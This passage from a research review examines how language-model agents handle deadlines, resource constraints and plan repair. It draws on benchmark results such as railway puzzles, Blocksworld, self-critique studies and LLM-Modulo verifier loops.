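|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63 | 3 | 34 | 12.1 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39 | 13 | 48 | 5.0 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4 | 55 | 41 | 1.9 times |

Fable 5.1 mostly took as long as the task needed, regardless of the time requested, although it responded more to requests for extra time on open-ended work. Most of the difference between Fable and Astra remained when each ran in the other's agent program, so it comes mainly from the models.

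These requests differ from deadlines because finishing early also counts as a miss, so the late runs are more relevant here. When Astra was late, it typically overran by about 15%. On the shortest request for each task, Fable was late 79% of the time and typically took 1.8 times as long as requested. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Fable to spend 75 seconds on one difficult question, it thought for ten minutes before checking the clock, which it said it was doing to pace itself, and answered after 15 minutes.

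The agents were also poor at predicting how long they would take without a time limit. The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three, but the median actual time was 13 minutes for Fable, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol. Depending on the model, 63% to 83% of forecasts were too high. Overestimating is safer than underestimating when there is a deadline, but an agent that expects to run out of time may skip work it could have finished.

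Estimates made afterwards were much better when the agents could see timestamps and other clues in the record of their work. With those clues, Sol's estimates were typically within about 7% of the true time. Without them, Sol's estimates were off by a factor of more than five, mostly on short questions, and the other two models' were off by a factor of about 2.6. The agents seem to infer elapsed time from the record and to have little sense of it otherwise.

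However, giving a model a clock is not enough to make it finish on time. In *Timely Machine*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how long models usually took on mathematics and science questions, then allowed them only 75% of that time. The models could call a timer at any point. DeepSeek-V3.2 used it on every question but finished only 33% to 75% of them on time, depending on the question set. GPT-5.1 rarely used the timer on two of the three sets and finished 33% to 48% of questions on time.

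Ma and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to manage its time. They first trained it on about a million examples of reasoning with a timer, along with other data. They then used reinforcement learning, with no reward for late answers and a larger reward for correct answers that used more of the available time. The share of answers on time rose from 30–48% to 52–56%, and most of the improvement came from the examples.

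When time is short, a smaller model can also beat a larger one because it works faster. Ma and colleagues gave models of different sizes the same amount of time to play text adventure games. In one game that responded instantly, with a limit of 50 to 120 seconds, a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) scored higher than models with 14 and 32 billion. When each move in the games took about 50 seconds to return a result, the model's speed mattered much less, and the largest model did best.

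## Competing explanations of the failures

An agent may put two dishes in a one-dish oven because it has the oven's capacity wrong or because it has lost track of what is in the oven. It may also have both right and still fail to schedule the cooking around them. The failed plan looks the same in all three cases, but stating the rules more clearly helps only in the first, and keeping a better record of the kitchen helps only in the second.

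Researchers have offered five main explanations for plans that break time or resource constraints: the agent does not know the rules, misreads the current state, cannot predict the effects of its plan, makes small errors that add up, or cannot satisfy many interacting constraints at once. A broader claim is that language models recall plausible plans and never search for valid ones.

### Railway puzzles with no second chance mid-run

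*Seeing Is Not Planning* tests several of these explanations on the same puzzles. Each puzzle in its benchmark, Railbound-Bench (November 2026), is a grid with some fixed rails, a few numbered railway cars, and one or two engines that the cars must reach. The model receives a picture of the board and the written rules, and adds pieces of track to empty cells. Its budget is the fewest pieces with which a search program solved the puzzle, so it has little room for detours.

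The model submits the whole layout at once. A simulator then moves all the cars together, one cell per step. The layout fails if a car runs off the rails, collides with another, reaches its engine out of turn or skips a required stop. Some boards also have gates that open or close when a car crosses a button, or points that switch each time a car enters them.

Two of these constraints are familiar. The order of arrival works like a precedence rule, and each rail cell is a resource that only one car can use at a time. But the model also has to build the routes, and a piece of track that guides one car correctly can send another the wrong way.

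Nine models tried 200 hard puzzles, and five of them also tried 1,000 puzzles of mixed difficulty. They had no tools and could not run code. After a failed answer they saw images of the failed run and could submit a new layout, up to five answers in total. These are the percentages of puzzles solved:

| Model | Hard: first answer | Hard: within five | Mixed: first answer | Mixed: within five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
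| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30.5 | 59.5 | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.5 | 39.5 | 59.6 | 83.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 2.5 | 10.0 | not run | not run |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.5 | 5.5 | 31.9 | 50.0 |
| MiniMax-M3.1 Flash | 1.0 | 4.0 | not run | not run |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 26.6 | 50.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 16.1 |

Two Qwen3.5 models solved none of the hard puzzles. Random guessing also rarely worked on the mixed set, where 18 of 200,000 random layouts solved their puzzle, all on boards with a one-piece budget.

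### Rules, state and consequences

To find out where plans break down, the researchers gave GPT-6.1 Terra several tasks on 180 of the mixed puzzles, with three runs of each. They chose Terra because it solves about half of the mixed set, so its score has room to rise or fall.

| Task for GPT-6.1 Terra | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Copy the board from the picture without a mistake | 97.2 |
| Predict how a given working layout runs, from text | 91.3 |
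| Predict how a given working layout runs, from the picture | 70.2 |
| Build a working layout, first answer | 22.8 |
| Build one from an exact text version of the board | 24.3 |
| Build one without the rules for gates, stations and other mechanisms | 16.9 |

Misreading the board explains few of these failures. Even when Terra copied a board exactly, its first layout for that board failed 77% of the time. First-answer success was 1.5 percentage points higher when exact text replaced the picture, a difference that could be due to chance.

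That result may not carry over to agents that act step by step. The whole Railbound board is visible in one picture, whereas an agent in Robotouille's kitchen must track a state that changes with every action. Both GPT-4o and newer models made mistakes about that state.

Not knowing the rules matters more, but it does not explain most failures. Without the rules for the mechanisms, Terra scored about 6 points lower on the first answer and about 10 points lower within five answers, so the images of its failed runs did not make up for the missing rules. Even with every rule in the prompt, more than three-quarters of its first layouts failed. GPT-4o also failed most pairs of recipes in Recipe2Plan when given the correct constraints.

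Terra could also learn a rule from examples. When the researchers hid one mechanism's rule and asked for predictions from a picture, Terra was right 40% of the time. Two example runs on other boards raised this to 64%, close to the 69% it reached with the written rule.

The 91.3% makes the evidence on prediction look more clear-cut than it is. Terra had to give the position and heading of every car, and the state of every gate and switch, after 1, 3, 5 and 10 steps. An answer counted as correct only if all four states were right. From text, its accuracy for a single state fell from 99% at the first step to 93% at the tenth. But 90% of the working layouts were still running at step 10, so the test rarely reached the end of a run, where a car might arrive out of turn.

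Terra also missed some effects of distant changes. On 22 puzzles, the researchers changed one piece of track far from a car's starting point. Terra's predictions from text were right 92% of the time when the change did not affect that car's route, and 79% when it did.

Even so, Terra predicts far better than it plans. A model that can follow a layout this reliably should be able to test many layouts of its own and reject the bad ones before answering. Either Terra does not do this, or it tries too few to find one that works.

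### When small errors add up

A longer plan gives a model more chances to make a mistake, so even a small error rate per action could be enough to make the whole plan fail. AsyncPlan-XXL allows a rough test of this explanation. There, the average share of correct plans fell from 96% with 5 actions to 5% with 100.

Suppose each action has the same chance of an error, *e*, and errors are independent. Then a plan with *n* actions is correct with probability (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Plans with 5 actions were correct 96% of the time, so (1 − *e*)<sup>5</sup> = 0.96 and *e* is about 0.8%. A plan with 100 actions is 20 groups of five, so it should be correct with probability 0.96<sup>20</sup>, or about 44%.

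The observed 5% is far lower. But the larger tasks also have many more precedence rules per action, and the model could just as well make its errors on the rules. The average number of rules rises from 3.7 to 271, about 73 times as many, and 0.96<sup>73</sup> is about 5%. This table compares both calculations with the results that Zhang and colleagues obtained:

| Actions | Expected, same risk per action (%) | Expected, same risk per rule (%) | Observed, all outputs (%) | Observed, usable outputs (%) |
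|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96 | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| 10 | 92 | 91 | 83 | 87 |
| 20 | 85 | 80 | 70 | 76 |
| 30 | 78 | 67 | 40 | 57 |
| 50 | 66 | 42 | 19 | 36 |
| 100 | 44 | 5 | 5 | 22 |

The match at 100 actions is something of a coincidence. At 50 actions, a constant risk per rule predicts that the models would do about twice as well as they did. Most of the failures at 100 were also missing or malformed answers, not the planning errors the calculation covers. Excluding those answers raises the result to 22%, still half of what a constant risk per action predicts. That comparison is flawed too, because the models that still produced usable answers at 100 actions were probably the better ones.

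Results for individual models fit the calculation even less well. GPT-5-mini completed 96% of the 5-action tasks and 94% of the 20-action tasks, whereas independent errors would give 85% at 20 actions. At 50 actions it completed 8%, compared with a predicted 66%. Independent errors would produce a gradual decline, so this sudden drop would fit better with a limit on how much the model can work out or write before it gives up.

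The calculation therefore rules out one simple version of the explanation, in which every action carries the same independent risk of error. Errors could instead become more likely as the plan grows, or one error could cause others, but the calculation cannot show which alternative is correct.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found both effects in a different kind of task, where models were given the plan and all the knowledge they needed and only had to carry out the steps. Accuracy on each step still fell as the number of steps increased. Models were also more likely to make a mistake when the context contained their own earlier mistakes, and larger models were no less prone to this. Reasoning before each answer reduced the effect. Similarly, when a model writes a long schedule in one go, a wrong finishing time early on could make later ones less reliable, though AsyncPlan-XXL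 does not test this.

### When constraints interact

Some constraints can be met one at a time, but others interact, so satisfying one makes another harder to satisfy. In the railway puzzles, cars interact when they use the same rails. The researchers counted the cells that two or more cars share in a known solution, and compared puzzles that took their search program a similar amount of work.

Among puzzles of medium search effort, Terra solved 76% within five answers when the cars shared at most two cells, but 4% when they shared more than twelve. GPT-6.1 Sol's solve rate fell from 100% to 80% between the same two groups. Terra's failures still rose with the number of shared cells after the researchers adjusted for search effort, board size, number of cars, track budget and length of run. For Sol, the number of shared cells no longer made a clear difference after these adjustments, but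 opposing traffic on the same rails did.

This is the best evidence that interaction is a separate source of difficulty. The evidence is correlational, because the researchers did not build pairs of puzzles that differ only in how much the routes overlap. The count of shared cells also comes from one solution per puzzle, and other solutions may share fewer.

Strong and weak models fail in different ways. On the mixed set, 47% of Sol's failed first answers involved a collision, a wrong order of arrival or a car in the wrong engine, compared with only 12% of Terra's. Two-thirds of Terra's failed layouts sent a car off the rails, and another 17% were malformed answers. Terra often did not connect a car to its destination, so its plans failed before the cars could interfere with each other. Some of these derailments may still come from interaction between routes, because a model can spoil one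 car's route by laying a piece for another.

Tests on schedules point in the same direction, with a qualification. Jain and Wetter (2025), in *R-ConstraintBench*, compared problems that have only precedence rules with problems that also have time windows, periods when a resource is unavailable, and pairs of tasks that must not overlap. These are the Labelbox tests in which GPT-5 and o3 did best. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and give the share of feasible schedules, with more weight on problems that have more constraints:

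| Model | Precedence only | All types of constraint | Data-center move |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| o3 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.21 |
| Grok 4 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| o4-mini | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.03 |

Jain and Wetter conclude that the interaction of constraints is the main bottleneck. This is consistent with the results for Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which handled long chains of precedence rules but failed most of the mixed problems. However, it does not explain the results for GPT-5 and o3 on the artificial problems, where the extra constraints hardly affected performance. Both models did worse on the data-center problems, which combine the same types of constraint in a more realistic story.

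Grok 4's performance may instead have dropped because time windows can rule out an easy strategy, doing the tasks one after another. That strategy is enough when there are only precedence rules, since the tests do not reward speed. The results cannot separate this explanation from interaction between constraints because the tests did not add each type of constraint by itself.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 studies of agents, describes a similar gap between single constraints and whole plans. It reports, for example, that GPT-4 produced a valid travel itinerary only 0.6% of the time in a test called TravelPlanner, although it met individual constraints far more often. Independent errors would also produce such a gap. If a plan has ten constraints and the model independently meets each one 80% of the time, it meets all ten only 11% of the time.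 The gap is evidence of interaction only if it is larger than the separate error rates imply.

Terra's results could also reflect how little it reasons. The token totals in *Seeing Is Not Planning* average roughly 1,600 tokens per answer for Terra and 8,500 for Sol on the mixed puzzles, including reasoning. Copying a board or following a given layout takes one pass, but building a layout means trying alternatives, and 1,600 tokens leave little room for that. Part of the gap between Terra's predictions and its plans may therefore come from too little reasoning, but the paper did not test Terra with more.

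However, more reasoning alone is not enough. On the hard puzzles, DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash used about 100,000 tokens per answer and solved 10% within five answers, while GPT-6 Astra used about 7,000 and solved 39.5%.

### Do language models search for plans?

Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, has long argued that language models do not try alternatives at all. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) divide planning into two parts. The first is knowledge of what actions do, what they require, and which recipes usually work. The second is the ability to assemble that knowledge into a plan whose parts do not interfere with each other.

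One explanation is that language models have plenty of knowledge about planning, because their training text is full of it, but cannot assemble it into a plan. A model can retrieve something close to plans it has seen and adapt the wording. The result looks convincing as long as nobody has to carry it out, as with a general plan for a wedding. Proponents of this explanation also argue that a model takes the same time to produce each token however hard the question is, so it cannot be working through the possibilities as a search program does.

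Their main evidence comes from *PlanBench* (2022), a collection of planning tasks for language models. Many of the tasks use Blocksworld, in which the model has to rearrange stacks of blocks one block at a time. A variant called Mystery Blocksworld keeps the problems the same but gives the actions and facts misleading names. Changing the names doesn't affect a conventional planning program, so a model that truly plans should also be able to solve the renamed problems.

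GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 ordinary Blocksworld problems but only 1 of 600 with the misleading names. Kambhampati and colleagues also report that models guessed working plans more often when the test ignored how actions interfere with each other. This supports their claim that assembling the plan is the weak point, and is consistent with the effect of shared rails.

Their argument about time per token applies less well to reasoning models, which can write thousands of tokens before they answer and so spend more time on harder problems. OpenAI's o1, the first widely used model of this kind, appeared in September 2024. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) tested its preview version, which solved 97.8% of the ordinary Blocksworld problems, 52.8% of those with misleading names and 37.3% of those with random strings as names.

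The same group, which includes Kambhampati, then described o1 as an approximate reasoner and earlier models as approximate retrievers. Their first report on o1, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), had still held that retrieval alone cannot solve planning in general. On this account, o1 was a new type of system rather than a counterexample to that view.

Valmeekam and colleagues also found that o1 solved only 23.6% of 110 larger problems, which needed at least 20 steps. When they made a problem's goal impossible, o1 correctly identified the problem as unsolvable in 27% of cases and wrote a complete but useless plan in 54%. A thorough search would have shown that no plan existed.

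Later models have largely solved these tests. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports averages of about 97% for Gemini 3 Flash and 77% for GPT-5-mini on four PlanBench sets, two of them with altered names. Smaller models can also solve problems with altered names if they reason long enough. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026), the open model QwQ-32B typically needed 15,000 to 20,000 tokens to solve a Mystery Blocksworld problem, far more than for an ordinary one. But *EvoPlan* (2026) still reports scores of zero for direct planning with altered names.

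PlanBench's Blocksworld problems are small, with at most five blocks and 16 steps. The fullest reply to the retrieval argument uses much larger ones. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, created 360 new tasks of eight kinds, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. A validation program checked every plan, and the models had no tools. These are the numbers of tasks solved, first with ordinary names and then with random strings in their place:

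| Planner | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (conventional planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini identified familiar puzzles behind the random names in four of the eight kinds of task. For example, it identified Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes, from the structure alone. Retrieval of known plans could explain its success on those tasks, but not easily on the other four kinds, where it never identified the puzzle and still solved 134 tasks, compared with 141 under ordinary names.

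*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) treats the claim that language models fundamentally lack the reasoning for planning as an early view that newer models have made outdated.

But success on these tasks does not always require search. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal from scratch. This method works from any starting arrangement and never requires choosing between conflicting options. The models also did especially well on tasks with repetitive patterns of actions. In Rovers, one of the resource-management tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 of 45 problems and LAMA solved 34.

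The tests have no durations or deadlines and accept any valid plan, however long. Tight schedules rule out many safe strategies, such as doing one job at a time.

The railway puzzles allow fewer shortcuts because their budgets leave little spare track. They are also new, and random layouts almost never solve them. GPT-6.1 Sol still solved two-thirds of the mixed set on its first answer, and it could hardly have done so by recalling finished plans.

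## What feedback must supply for a repair to succeed

On the hard railway puzzles, GPT-6.1 Sol solved about twice as many within five answers as with its first, but GPT-4o and o1-mini repaired few of their broken cooking plans even with detailed criticism. Returning a failed plan to a model produces a working one only if several things go right:

- Something detects the fault.
- It does so while the agent can still change the decision that caused the fault.
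- The message points to that decision, or at least narrows the search for it.
- The model uses the message.
- The new plan does not break a rule that the old one kept.
- The agent gets there before it runs out of attempts or time.

A repair needs all six conditions to hold. If each held 90% of the time, independently of the others, a repair would succeed only 53% of the time.

### Valid steps to a missed deadline

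Suppose the cook with one oven works step by step, chops the potatoes first and puts them straight into the oven. Both actions are valid, so neither causes an error. The fish goes in at minute 40, as soon as the oven is free, and the cook starts plating it at minute 55. The first error comes at minute 57, when the deadline passes before the fish is plated. By then it is too late to change the decision at minute 0 to start with the potatoes.

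An environment that reports only broken rules cannot warn the cook before one is broken. To warn at minute 0, it would have to work out the earliest possible finish after each choice, which in a large kitchen means solving the scheduling problem itself.

If the agent submits its whole plan before anything runs, an ordinary verifier is enough. It calculates that plating ends at minute 60 and rejects the plan while the cook can still bake the fish first and finish at minute 55. SafeMindAgent has the same advantage because it checks its list of actions before running any of them. But the verifier needs every duration in advance, and in some environments, such as TimeArena, the agent learns a duration only by starting the action.

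### Models as their own critics

If a model could find its own mistakes, no one would have to write a verifier. Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, tested whether GPT-4 could do this on 100 Blocksworld problems. GPT-4 wrote a plan and then judged in a separate prompt whether the plan was valid. If it rejected the plan, its criticism went into the prompt for the next attempt, for up to 15 rounds.

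GPT-4 solved 40 of 100 problems with a single answer, 55 when it critiqued its own plans, and 88 when VAL, an exact verifier, critiqued them instead. The researchers note that the gain from 40 to 55 may come partly from having more attempts. GPT-4 recognized 54 of the 55 valid final plans, but it also approved 38 of the 45 invalid ones, so 41% of the plans it approved did not work.

Those 38 false approvals overstate how badly GPT-4 judged individual plans, because the loop stops at the first approval and the count leaves out the invalid plans GPT-4 had already correctly rejected. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, also tested GPT-4's judgments outside the loop, where it approved 18.6% of invalid Blocksworld plans. Even that rate is a problem in a loop, because every round gives GPT-4 another chance to approve an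 invalid plan. If its errors were independent, it would approve at least one of four invalid plans 56% of the time.

The same study compared self-criticism with an exact verifier on four kinds of problem, using 100 of each and allowing up to 15 rounds. The first three columns of numbers give the percentage of problems solved. The last two come from the separate test of GPT-4's judgments.

| Problem | One answer | Self-criticism | Exact verifier, naming the first error | Invalid answers approved (%) | Valid answers rejected (%) |
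|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 38 | 10.4 | 20.7 |
| Graph coloring | 16 | 2 | 37 | 6.5 | 95.8 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 87 | 18.6 | 15.5 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 8 | 0.5 | 97.1 |

Graph coloring is the closest of these to scheduling. The model must color the points of a graph so that no two connected points have the same color. If the points are jobs of equal length, the connections join jobs that need the same tool, and the colors are time slots, a valid coloring is a timetable with no double bookings. GPT-4 rejected almost every correct coloring, so the loop discarded them and ended with worse answers. Its criticism often mentioned connections that did not exist. In the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, GPT-4 sometimes calculated that an expression equaled 24 and still marked it wrong.

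Self-criticism works much better when the model has to check a plan the way a verifier does. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) instructed models to look up each action's preconditions in turn, check whether they hold, and write down the resulting state. With up to ten rounds of this, Gemini 1.5 Pro's success on Blocksworld rose from 49.8% to 85.5%. A majority vote among five separate checks raised it to 89.3%, close to the 91.5% the model reached with an exact verifier.

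The instructions accounted for nearly all of the gain. Bohnet and colleagues removed parts of the checking prompt one after another, using 1,000 problems with three to seven blocks:

| Checking prompt | First answer (%) | After ten rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 55.7 | 79.5 |
| Without the rules of the task | 56.0 | 74.4 |
| Also without the step-by-step procedure | 55.2 | 64.0 |
| Also without the instruction to verify every action | 56.1 | 57.5 |

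Such a check would catch the impossible 45-minute plan in the kitchen example. At minute 15 the model would have to list what is in the oven, and the list would show that the potatoes are there and the fish cannot go in. The experiments do not cover schedules with many overlapping jobs, which need more bookkeeping than Blocksworld, where only one thing happens at a time.

False approvals remained the most common error in these experiments, and smaller models gained less. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 improved modestly on a delivery task and not at all on Blocksworld. In *Framing Goal-Directed Reasoning with Critique-Centric Refinement for LLM-Symbolic Planning*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested another small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 480 problems of eight kinds. Without special training, it also improved only slightly, from 32.9% solved by reasoning step by step to 34.8% when it also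 refined its own answers.

### An exact verifier in the loop

The best-known design for re-prompting with exact checks is LLM-Modulo, from Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, the position paper that also contains the retrieval argument. The model proposes plans, and a set of programs called critics checks them. Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, built it for four scheduling tasks as follows:

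1. A program writes a prompt with the task, the required format and worked examples.
2. The model returns a complete plan.
3. A format critic checks whether the other programs can read the plan.
4. If they can, further critics check the constraints, such as the length of each stay or the times when people are free.
5. Any critic that finds a fault sends a message to a controller.
6. The controller combines the messages with the original task and the failed plan, and prompts the model again.
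7. The loop ends when every critic approves the plan or after ten rounds.

For one trip to Myrtle Beach, the critics reported that the chosen room required a longer stay and that the breakfast on day 3 was not in the data. The model then had to fix the whole itinerary.

This table shows the percentage of tasks solved with one answer and within ten rounds:

| Task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
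|---|---|---|---|
| Travel with a budget and preferences | 2.8 → 15.0 | 8.3 → 23.9 | 4.4 → 25.0 |
| Route through several cities | 6.2 → 12.1 | 3.4 → 40.0 | 39.4 → 47.0 |
| Meeting friends around a city | 32.8 → 51.9 | 49.1 → 59.8 | 57.1 → 69.5 |
| Finding a time in shared calendars | 36.9 → 61.6 | 56.1 → 83.3 | 72.9 → 88.8 |

The feedback loop improved every model on every task, but it could not make up for a model whose plans were rarely close to correct. With ten friends to meet, feedback raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's successes from 11 to 32 out of 100. GPT-4o-mini solved none of the 200 ten-city routes with or without feedback.

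An exact verifier guarantees that the loop never accepts a plan that breaks a constraint the verifier checks, but it doesn't guarantee that the loop will find a valid plan. Kambhampati and colleagues call the first property soundness, which comes from the critics, and the second completeness, which depends on what the model can propose. In the travel task, GPT-4o ended about 76% of its runs without an approved itinerary, which is safer than returning an invalid one but still leaves the traveler without a plan.

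The guarantee also covers only what the critics check. Gundawar, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework*, tried the travel task with some of the critics switched off. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced a fully valid itinerary for 5% of requests with all the critics on, but for 1.1% with only the format critic, because the loop then accepted any itinerary in the right format. The critic in the meeting task checks whether each meeting is possible, but not whether the traveler meets as many friends as possible, which is the goal. It would therefore approve a plan that leaves out a friend the traveler had time to see.

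A verifier's rules can also be wrong. If they leave out the minute it takes to move a hot dish, the verifier will approve dinner plans that fail in a real kitchen. Writing the rules takes work, but language models can help. GPT-4 Turbo wrote code for several of the travel critics, and the researchers usually had to make only small corrections.

### What the message points to

A verifier finds the inequality that a plan violates, which may be far from the decision that caused the violation. For the dinner that starts with chopping, the verifier would report that plating the fish ends three minutes late, even though nothing is wrong with the plating. Moving the washing-up is possible but would not help, because it does not delay the meal.

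Even a message that named the oven order could mislead. The finishing time depends on two choices:

| Cook's first job | Potatoes first in the oven | Fish first in the oven |
|---|---|---|
| Chopping potatoes | minute 60 | minute 65 |
| Seasoning fish | minute 65 | minute 55 |

Changing either choice alone in the 60-minute plan makes dinner five minutes later, and only changing both meets the deadline. A model that tries one change at a time and keeps only improvements would return to the original plan.

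A better message would identify the longest chain of steps causing the delay, which is chop, roast, bake and plate the fish. The recipes require every link in this chain except roasting before baking. If the model reverses only that link, the plan takes 65 minutes, and the longest chain becomes chop, season, bake, roast and plate the potatoes. The next message can then identify another order that the recipes don't require, chopping before seasoning. Reversing it gives the 55-minute plan. The model needs both messages and has to accept a worse plan after the first.

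Experiments have given mixed results on how much detail helps. In the 2023 study by Valmeekam and colleagues, GPT-4 solved 37 of 50 Blocksworld problems when the verifier reported only that a plan was invalid, and 43 when it named either the first error or all of them, a difference that could be due to chance. Stechly and colleagues used twice as many problems and found a larger gap, from 60% when GPT-4 was told only that the plan was invalid to 87% when it was also told the first error. For graph coloring, however, GPT-4 solved 38% with no error details, 37% with the first error and 34% with a full list.

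They conclude that detail in feedback often makes little difference, but their Blocksworld result is a clear exception, probably because Blocksworld errors tend to be close to their causes. A message that a block cannot move because another is on top of it makes the missing step obvious. In graph coloring, a message that two connected points are both red does not show which one should change, and changing either may create another clash. Deadlines and shared tools cause faults more like those in graph coloring.

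Listing every fault rarely helped more than naming only the first. Gundawar and colleagues found the same with GPT-4o-mini on shared-calendar tasks, where naming the first fault worked about as well as listing them all. Telling the model only whether its plan was correct was consistently worse than giving it the full list.

Liu and colleagues built a critic that identifies why a plan fails: no action provides something the plan needs, the action that provides it comes too late, or another action undoes it before it is needed. If a plan stacks a block before picking it up, for example, the critic reports that the two actions are in the wrong order. They also trained Qwen3.5-9B to write plans and to correct them using these messages. Its success rate was 81.7% before correction and 85.2%, 88.3% and 90.8% after one, two and three rounds. Three rounds therefore repaired about half of the initial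 failures. The training probably matters as much as the messages, and the tasks have no durations or deadlines.

### Clear messages that models do not use

A model can repeat a mistake even after receiving a correct, specific message about it. GPT-4o did this in Robotouille, where it often recovered after breaking a rule and then broke it again.

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured this problem under nearly ideal conditions. Five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, answered questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake. GPT-4.1 mini could see the correct answer and, for some question sets, a full solution, but a filter removed the final answer from its explanation. The model being tested then tried again, up to ten times, and could see all its earlier answers and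 the feedback on them.

Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds and then more slowly. Jiang and colleagues compared it with the accuracy the models would have reached by using all the valid feedback. Even the best models ended 15% to 25% below that level on AIME, a mathematics competition, and 3% to 8% below it on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

Poor explanations caused few of the remaining errors. For four of the question sets, Jiang and colleagues had o4-mini classify the problems that the two versions of Claude never solved. It attributed 63% to 100% of them, depending on the set and the version, to a failure to use clear and accurate feedback. On multiple-choice questions, models often returned to the same one or two options after being told those options were wrong.

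It remains unclear why models fail to correct some answers after feedback. Jiang and colleagues found no consistent link with the model's confidence, the familiarity of the topic or the number of reasoning steps, and different models got stuck on different questions. Detailed explanations worked better than only telling the model its answer was wrong. For Llama 4 Maverick on AIME, the difference was 27 percentage points. Generating 25 answers and discarding those the model had already given also helped, but some errors remained.

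None of these questions involve planning, but reasoning models from 2025 also differed in how well they used feedback on plans. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, gave DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini Blocksworld problems with ordinary names, random words, or misleading names that a language model had learned to choose. In a second condition, a verifier returned feedback on failed plans, for up to three rounds. These are the percentages solved:

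| Names | DeepSeek-R1: one answer | With feedback | o4-mini: one answer | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89 | 92 | 92 | 96 |
| Random words | 56 | 80 | 44 | 52 |
| Deliberately misleading | 33 | 76 | 40 | 44 |

Feedback had little left to repair when the names were ordinary. With misleading names, it raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 33% to 76%, but o4-mini's by only four points. That difference disappeared in a door-unlocking task that also used misleading names, where both models roughly doubled their scores but stayed below a third.

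If a model does not reliably act on a message, the program around it can sometimes enforce the message. In the travel task, Gundawar and colleagues deleted rooms that a critic had ruled out from the prompt, so the model could not choose them again. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 21.1% to 36.1%, but GPT-4o-mini's barely changed. Deletion works for a room that can never fit, but it would not work for the oven order, because putting the potatoes in first is wrong only given the deadline and the other durations.

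### New faults and the end of the budget

A model can fix the error described in one feedback message but break another rule in doing so. To save the three minutes in the dinner plan, it could put the fish in the oven at minute 37. The plan would then end on time, but both dishes would be in the oven from minute 37 to minute 40.

Travel plans have the same problem because, as Gundawar and colleagues point out, changing the accommodation affects both transport and the budget. In their first study, the feedback loop raised the share of individual user requirements that GPT-4 Turbo's itineraries met from 51.9% to 62.1%. The share of itineraries that met every constraint rose from 4.4% to 20.6%, so most still broke at least one constraint after ten rounds.

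A complete rewrite can lose parts of a plan that were already correct, and smaller changes reduce that risk. Liu and colleagues compared local corrections with complete rewrites, using similar training and the same kind of feedback. Rewriting gained more in the first round but soon stalled. After three rounds, local corrections had added 9.2 percentage points, rewriting the plan 6.7, and rewriting both the plan and the reasoning 7.3. However, correcting the dinner plan through local changes alone would mean going through the 65-minute plan.

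More rounds of feedback usually help, but each tends to add less than the one before. The local corrections gained 3.5 points in the first round, 3.1 in the second and 2.5 in the third. More thorough checking also takes more model calls. When Bohnet and colleagues checked each plan with five votes instead of one, success on the larger Blocksworld problems rose from about 80% to 85%, but calls to the model rose from about 6 per problem to 14.

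Running out of attempts does not show whether a valid plan exists. If the dinner had to be ready by minute 54, no plan would work, and the verifier would correctly reject every attempt. It would also reject every attempt if a valid plan existed but the model never found it.

The agent also cannot rely on the model to recognize an impossible task. Valmeekam and colleagues tested o1-preview on Blocksworld problems with random strings as names. It identified only 16% of the impossible problems and wrongly declared 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible. A verifier that checks finished plans cannot test a claim that a problem is impossible, because there is no plan to check. Showing that a 54-minute dinner is impossible, for example, requires ruling out both oven orders.

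## Feedback compared with starting again

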